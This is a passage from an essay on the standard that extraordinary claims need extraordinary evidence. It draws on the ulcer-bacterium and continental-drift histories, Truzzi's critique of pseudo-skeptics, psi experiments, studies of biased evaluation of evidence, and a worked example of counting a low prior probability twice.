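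The field took about eleven years to go from ridicule to an official recommendation, and the demand for better evidence led researchers to produce it. The feared loop did not happen, partly because the claim was so outrageous. Truzzi had observed that a bizarre anomaly may get noticed more easily, even though it is harder to get accepted. Martin Blaser, an infectious disease specialist, called a 1983 talk by Marshall "the most preposterous thing I'd ever heard", and later became a leading researcher on the bacterium. David Forman, a cancer researcher, thought the idea was crazy but worth disproving, and was eventually convinced by it.

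The loop fits the decades before Marshall rather better. The bacterial hypothesis had already faded by 1954, when Eddy Palmer is usually credited with ending interest in it. He examined 1,180 people and reported no bacteria in the stomach lining, but he had used a stain unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked the usual account by searching 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed them in any detail, whereas 145 mentioned acid.

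Skeptics had reasons besides prejudice. Earlier researchers had blamed other bacteria, and nobody could reproduce their results. Surgeons had also found that cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion often worked. But Freedberg and Barron reported spiral bacteria in ulcer patients in 1940, and hardly anyone followed this up. That is much closer to what the critics fear, since a small, inconclusive study of an unpopular idea is the kind that needs a larger study after it.

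In *Reconceptualizing peptic ulcers as a psychosomatic disorder*, Dong (2026) denies that the bacterium causes ulcers and blames psychological stress. But after the antibiotic trials, the burden of proof lies with the challenger, and part of Dong's theory relies on nodes in the stomach wall that are still hypothetical.

### The rejected claims that failed

People retell the stories of Wegener and Marshall because both men turned out to be largely right. The seven other submissions that the Australian society rejected in 1983 have not become famous. Some ideas about ulcers also deserved to fail. Edward Rosenow, whose work was well known in the early twentieth century, thought that bacteria from infected teeth and tonsils caused ulcers, and he advised surgeons to remove the sources of infection. Later researchers could not replicate his findings.

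Rejected claims that later prove true reveal little, on their own, about how well reviewers judge. Suppose reviewers assess 1,010 extraordinary claims, of which 10 are true. Careful reviewers reject 950 of the 1,000 false claims and 5 of the 10 true ones. Reviewers who toss a coin reject about 500 false claims and about 5 true ones. Historians could later describe about five neglected discoveries in either case, but the careful reviewers accept only 50 false claims, while the coin-tossers accept about 500.

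A fair test would take every claim that a field rejected over some period and count how many later proved correct. Radomski and colleagues come closest to an estimate, saying that prematurely abandoned hypotheses are "already quite rare". The most prominent cases they name are drift, the ulcer bacteria and Mendel's genetics. They argue that some scientists usually keep defending a good hypothesis, so it becomes controversial instead of being generally rejected. Their estimate is an informed impression, not a count, and it can't include correct ideas that nobody revived.

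Deming's example of the impact 12,900 years ago is a useful comparison because nobody yet knows whether it will be vindicated. The idea is called the Younger Dryas impact hypothesis, after the cold period that began then. It has not won general acceptance since Deming defended it against the geologists Nicholas Pinter and Scott Ishman. In 2023 Vance Holliday and a large group of colleagues published what they called a comprehensive refutation. In 2025 supporters reported that quartz grains from three archaeological sites in the United States show signs of extreme pressure.

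Scientists have published papers for and against this hypothesis for well over a decade, so the label "extraordinary" hasn't kept them from considering it, though it may have made them less receptive. But Deming can't count the hypothesis as a correct discovery that the standard kept out unless it turns out to be correct.

### Accepting a claim and pursuing it

Defenders can admit that scientists treated drift badly and still keep the standard, because it governs which theories scientists should accept, not which ones they may pursue. Sagan wanted scientists to pursue extraordinary ideas. Šešelja gives a reason to pursue theories that nobody should yet accept. Even the best current theory may run into trouble, and scientists will then need an alternative that somebody has already developed.

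She and Weber set out conditions that are enough to make a theory worth pursuing. It should explain something important, be about as unified and as well connected to other sciences as its main rival, and offer ways of working on its major problems. They argue that drift met all these conditions. Jeffreys, for example, objected that earthquake waves show that the layer beneath the crust is rigid, so continents couldn't move through it. Wegener answered that a material can be rigid under a sudden shock and still flow under slow pressure over millions of years. He hadn't proved that the Earth behaves this way, but geologists could see from his answer what to investigate next.

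Many of them saw drift this way. The American geologist Chester Longwell thought it might produce valuable results as a working hypothesis, "to be tested and tried fairly along with others". Others ridiculed it, including Charles Schuchert, who was still talking about "the Wegener sliding circus" in 1931. American geologists had less excuse than most for ridiculing drift, because their own preferred method was to compare several working hypotheses before settling on one.

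The distinction doesn't tell anyone how much to spend. A theory can be worth pursuing for a field without every scientist having a duty to work on it. Fano and Macchia want science policy to support heretical research, though only "in a minimal way". People who agree that telepathy is very improbable can still reasonably differ on whether to fund research on it. Truzzi noted that psychologists might reasonably ignore telepathy while a military agency reasonably paid for research on it, because the agency would have far more to lose by missing a real effect.

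Gatekeepers can also confuse the evidence needed to act on a claim with the evidence needed to discuss it. Health agencies were right to wait for trials before recommending antibiotics to millions of people, because they needed to know that the drugs worked. Conference organisers only need to decide whether a result is worth discussing. Marshall had an unexplained bacterium in all his duodenal ulcer patients, and if he had been wrong, the society would have wasted one place on its programme.

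## Denial presented as doubt, and higher standards for unwelcome claims

The last step in applying the standard is deciding who must prove what. Truzzi thought many critics of the paranormal got this step wrong in their own favour.

### Truzzi's case against "pseudo-skeptics"

In *On Pseudo-Skepticism* (1987), a short editorial in his own journal, *Zetetic Scholar*, Truzzi wrote that a true skeptic says the claimant has not proved the case, and carries on using established theories. Because this skeptic asserts nothing, he has nothing to prove. But a critic who says that fraud or a flaw in the procedure produced the result is making a claim, and has to support it. Truzzi used the term "pseudo-skeptics" for people who deny a claim but call themselves skeptics.

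In a longer article in the same issue, Truzzi borrowed the philosopher W. V. Quine's distinction between nonbelief, which is not holding a sentence true, and disbelief, which is holding it false. Disbelief is therefore itself a belief. For example, someone who disbelieves in ghosts believes that there are none.

Truzzi's main example was an experiment on psi, the umbrella term for telepathy, precognition and similar powers. He complained that when critics discover that a high-scoring subject had a chance to cheat, many assume that the subject did, even if there is no evidence of it and the subject has a reputation for honesty. He agreed that such a discovery makes the experiment much weaker evidence, and usually unconvincing. It refutes any claim that the experiment was "air tight", but it doesn't show what produced the scores. A critic who blames a particular artifact should show that it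 can produce such scores and probably did. The doctors who suspected that bismuth was protecting the stomach in Marshall's ulcer trial raised an objection that other researchers could test in this way, and the Austrian team tested it.

Some counter-explanations are extraordinary themselves. Truzzi mentioned critics who explained a UFO as a giant plasma, or a psi subject's success as an abnormal ability to hear high-pitched cues. He thought such critics might have to meet a heavier burden of proof than usual. But he conceded that if someone known to have cheated before had a chance to cheat again, it is reasonable to conclude that he probably did.

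Truzzi still accepted the Sagan standard. He repeated in the editorial that more extraordinary claims carry a heavier burden of proof, and Psi Encyclopedia's *Marcello Truzzi* quotes him expressing the same view in 2000. He also criticised believers. The Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso had defended the medium Eusapia Palladino, whom investigators had caught cheating, by saying that wigs don't disprove the existence of real hair. Truzzi thought people who argue like this expect critics to disprove every piece of evidence anyone has ever offered.

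### When disbelief is reasonable

The obvious reply to Truzzi is that a low prior probability justifies more than suspended judgment. A person who gives telepathy a probability of one in a million thinks it almost certainly doesn't exist, so he isn't undecided about it. Truzzi seems to have partly accepted this, since he wrote that science gives unproved claims "low priority and low probability" and allowed that disbelief is sometimes correct.

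Williams (2015), in *Are Different Standards Warranted to Evaluate Psi?*, recounts that in 1955 the chemist George Price granted that parapsychologists had won the argument over statistics and experimental method. Price still thought fraud and self-delusion more believable than a result that contradicted modern science. The psychologist C. E. M. Hansel argued similarly in 1966, though Williams says Hansel reported no evidence of fraud or error. Beauregard (1978), in *Comments on Marcello Truzzi's Paper*, defended Hansel's approach as a reasonable use of the burden of proof.

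An example with made-up numbers shows what each position gets right. Suppose that a subject scores very well at guessing cards, and that the only possible explanations are telepathy, cheating, a faulty procedure and luck. For simplicity, assume that any of the first three would be certain to produce the score.

| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Probability after the high score |
|---|---|---|
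| Telepathy | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% |
| Cheating | 1 in 1,000 | 47.6% |
| Faulty procedure | 1 in 1,000 | 47.6% |
| A lucky run this good | 1 in 10,000 | 4.8% |

A critic with these priors can be more than 99.9% sure the subject wasn't telepathic. But if he says the subject cheated, he is more likely to be wrong than right. If the subject is a known cheat and the prior probability of cheating was one in ten, the probability of cheating rises to about 99%, which agrees with Truzzi's concession.

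So a critic can disbelieve in telepathy without proving that any particular thing went wrong. He still has a burden of proof, because he needs reasons for putting the probability of telepathy at one in a million, but those reasons can come from physics and physiology rather than the experiment. Truzzi's objection applies to critics who go further and accuse a particular person or blame a particular fault, and to those who think any conceivable ordinary explanation will do, however unlikely. Williams quotes the statistician Jessica Utts, who pointed out that such a rule would eliminate most scientific findings.

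The word "pseudoskeptic" has since become a way to dismiss critics. The website velikovsky.info lists the traits of a pseudoskeptic and attaches quotations from Truzzi to several. People often credit such lists to Truzzi, but his editorial doesn't contain one. A self-described ufologist who reposted *On Pseudo-Skepticism* wanted every scientist to apply it to UFOs, and then asked Truzzi "just how heavy exactly" the burden of proof should become. The question is fair, but calling someone a pseudoskeptic doesn't answer it or show that a UFO report is credible.

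### Stricter standards for some claims than for others

Several critics of psi have openly said that they hold it to a higher standard. The psychologist Donald Hebb wrote in 1951 that J. B. Rhine's card-guessing experiments would have convinced psychologists "on almost any other issue". He still rejected them because telepathy made no sense to him in terms of physics or physiology, and he called his rejection prejudice "in the literal sense". In 2008 the psychologist Richard Wiseman said that remote viewing, the supposed power to see distant places, was proven by the standards of any other science, but that the paranormal needed higher standards.

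Hebb's "prejudice" is a prior probability, and there is nothing wrong with having one. Changing a standard after the results come in is harder to defend, and Williams accuses the psychologist Ray Hyman of doing so. In 1986 Hyman and the parapsychologist Charles Honorton agreed on rules for ganzfeld experiments, in which a person with halved ping-pong balls over the eyes and soft static in the ears tries to receive an image from someone else. They wrote that if a variety of investigators kept getting significant results under these rules, this would demonstrate a genuine anomaly. In 1994 Bem and Honorton reported that people in such experiments picked the right image 32% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Two years later Hyman objected that scientists in no other field would conclude from statistics alone that a phenomenon exists.

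That was a new requirement, and as Williams says, most biologists and psychologists would dispute it. Hyman soon had a better argument. In 1999 Julie Milton and Wiseman combined 30 newer studies and found no significant effect. Bem and two colleagues then added ten more studies and found a significant but smaller effect. A skeptic could reasonably say the results were too mixed to meet the 1986 condition, without adding another condition.

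Truzzi suspected that many skeptics were less critical of orthodox fields. He wanted those who called parapsychology a pseudoscience to look harder at the social sciences, and those who laughed at prophets to check the record of economic forecasters. He thought scientists should compare the results of faith healers with those of ordinary doctors before defending one and condemning the other. His comparison of a plesiosaur in Loch Ness with the Big Bang was poor, because astronomers had already detected the faint radiation that the Big Bang theory predicted. But his general advice is sound, because nobody can tell whether a standard is unusually strict without knowing how well other claims meet it.

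The blogger Scott Alexander named this problem in *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014). He imagined a Science Czar who receives a study showing that a minimum wage helps the economy. The Czar asks for a stricter level of statistical significance, then for a randomised trial, and when he has both, he worries about unpublished studies with the opposite result. Each objection is sensible, but he declares the question settled when someone shows him a statistically insignificant trend in six Ohio restaurants that suggests a minimum wage does harm.

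If the Czar had good reasons to doubt that a minimum wage helps, he was entitled to ask for more evidence, and he might even have been right to stay unconvinced. But those reasons don't make evidence from six restaurants strong.

Alexander's remedy is to ask whether people apply the same demand to everything else. He doesn't object to the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubting the statistics behind IQ, because Shalizi is just as critical of everyone else's statistics. Wagenmakers and colleagues also do fairly well by this test, since they wanted all psychologists to change their methods, not just those who study precognition. Believers can fail it too, like the people Alexander describes who find faults in twenty studies showing that a supplement doesn't cure cancer but never look for the same faults in the one study showing that it does.

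### Experiments on biased evaluation

Psychologists have tested whether people judge evidence by its conclusion. *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment, in which 48 Stanford students read two invented studies of the death penalty. One found that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. The researchers varied which study used which method, so that neither conclusion always came with the better design. The students then rated how well each study had been done, on a scale from −8 to 8.

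Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment with 118 people who took part online in 2014. The average ratings were:

| Who rated the studies | Study finding deterrence | Study finding no deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Supporters, 2014 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Opponents, 2014 | −0.6 | 2.3 |

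Both times, each side gave the better rating to the study it agreed with. Lord and colleagues also reported that reading the mixed evidence pushed the two sides further apart, but this finding has held up much less well. They had asked students how much their own views had changed and had no control group. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured people's views before and after reading has found the two sides moving apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that real polarization happens but is infrequent. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side, both sides moved in the direction of the evidence, so people can apparently rate an unwelcome study harshly and still learn from it.

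Scientists judge studies in a similar way. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013) describes a survey that Jonathan Koehler published in 1993. He wrote to 195 parapsychologists, of whom about 38% replied, and 131 skeptics, of whom about 30% replied. Each respondent read an invented ganzfeld study of high or low quality, usually with a result for or against telepathy. Both groups gave better ratings to studies that agreed with them. This tendency was somewhat stronger among skeptics, but the difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. With so few replies, the survey is weak evidence about which side is more biased.

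Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found a likely reason for such ratings. People spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs and tried harder to refute them. Since almost every study has flaws, a person who examines one study more closely than another will probably find more wrong with it.

These experiments don't settle whether people are being unreasonable. Supporters of the death penalty usually both want it to deter murder and believe that it does. If they have good grounds for that belief, they have some reason to suspect a hidden mistake in a study that contradicts it.

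Peter Ditto and David Lopez came closer to isolating the effect of preference in 1992. In one experiment, people had to decide which of two students was more intelligent. According to Decision Science News, people looked at only a few cards of information about a student they disliked before deciding. They needed less information to conclude that he was the less intelligent student than to conclude that he was the more intelligent one. In another experiment, people tested their saliva for a supposed enzyme deficiency with a paper strip that never changed colour. Those who had been told that an unchanged strip indicated the deficiency took longer to accept the result and were more likely to retest themselves. Even here, people who felt healthy had some reason to doubt a bad result.

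Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, addressed this problem more directly in four studies with 4,010 participants. Some participants rated the quality of a politically relevant study before learning its result, and the researchers used these ratings as an unbiased benchmark. Others rated the study knowing its result. What they already believed and what they wanted to be true independently biased their ratings, so prior beliefs explain only part of the double standard.

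### Counting implausibility twice

It is reasonable to ask for more evidence when a claim has a low prior probability, but not merely because one dislikes the claim, since disliking it doesn't make it less probable. Someone who fears that a false finding would do great harm can reasonably want more evidence before acting on it, though this fear doesn't make the finding less probable either.

Even a justified low prior must enter the calculation only once. Suppose the prior odds of a claim are 1 to 1,000, and four independent studies support it, each with a likelihood ratio of 50:

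1/1,000 × 50 × 50 × 50 × 50 = 6,250

The posterior odds are 6,250 to 1 in favour of the claim. Now suppose a critic reads each study and thinks that such an implausible result can't be worth much. He finds no particular fault, but marks each ratio down from 50 to 5:

1/1,000 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 0.625

The odds are now 0.625 to 1, a probability of about 38%. The critic has counted the claim's implausibility once in the prior and again in each of the four studies. He would have got the same answer by leaving the ratios at 50 and starting from odds of 1 to 10 million. So he says the claim has about one chance in a thousand but treats it as ten thousand times less likely. Each further study he marks down this way makes that gap ten times larger.

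The mistake is easy to make because an implausible result does make error more likely. In the card-guessing example, the high score raised the probability of cheating from 0.1% to 47.6%. But the calculation that produced this increase already used the low prior for telepathy. If the critic then treats the experiment as weaker evidence because cheating is now more likely, and recalculates the probability of telepathy, he uses the same prior twice.

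Discounting a study is justified when there are separate grounds for doubting it. A ratio of 50 could mean that the result is certain if the claim is true and would occur by chance 2% of the time if it is false. If fraud or error in studies of this kind also produces such results another 18% of the time, the total is 20% and the correct ratio is 5. The critic would then have the right number, but he would need evidence for the 18%.

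He should also ask whether the studies are independent. If there is a 1% chance that the same faulty software would produce all four results when the claim is false, their combined ratio can't be higher than 100. The posterior odds are then at most 1 to 10, even if each study looks excellent on its own.

### Reversing the result

A simple check for this kind of bias is to ask whether the same study would pass if its result had been the opposite. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) told people reading studies of the death penalty to ask themselves whether they would have given the same ratings if the study had come out the other way. This reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair as possible.

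*Morally offensive scientific findings activate cognitive chicanery* (Clark, Kerry and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments in which 7,040 people read summaries of research that were identical except for the conclusion. One summary described a survey of 1,278 people and reported that liberals were less willing than conservatives to change their minds in response to unwelcome evidence. The other version swapped "liberals" and "conservatives". Participants who found a conclusion morally offensive were more likely to say that the sample was too small, that the writing was incomprehensible or that data couldn't answer the question. They also tended to endorse contradictory complaints, such as that the finding was preposterous and that it was old news.

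Offence was more closely related to some complaints than to others. In the first experiment, with 397 participants, it correlated at 0.63 to 0.70 with the belief that data couldn't answer the question. Its three correlations with finding the summary confusing were close to zero, and one was slightly negative.

The check works for judgments about a study's methods, not for the final verdict on a claim. An editor who thinks telepathy very improbable should believe a negative result more readily than a positive one, even if both experiments used the same methods. But if she thinks 40 participants are too few when the result is positive, she shouldn't call the same experiment well designed when the result is negative.

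Sometimes it is reasonable to judge even the same methods differently depending on the result. Someone who wants to be famous as a psychic has a reason to fake a success but little reason to fake a failure, so controls against cheating matter more when the result is positive. Conversely, a small experiment can easily miss a weak effect, so a negative result may be little evidence against the effect. If an editor gives a reason like this, the researchers can address it, for instance by bringing in a magician to look for tricks.
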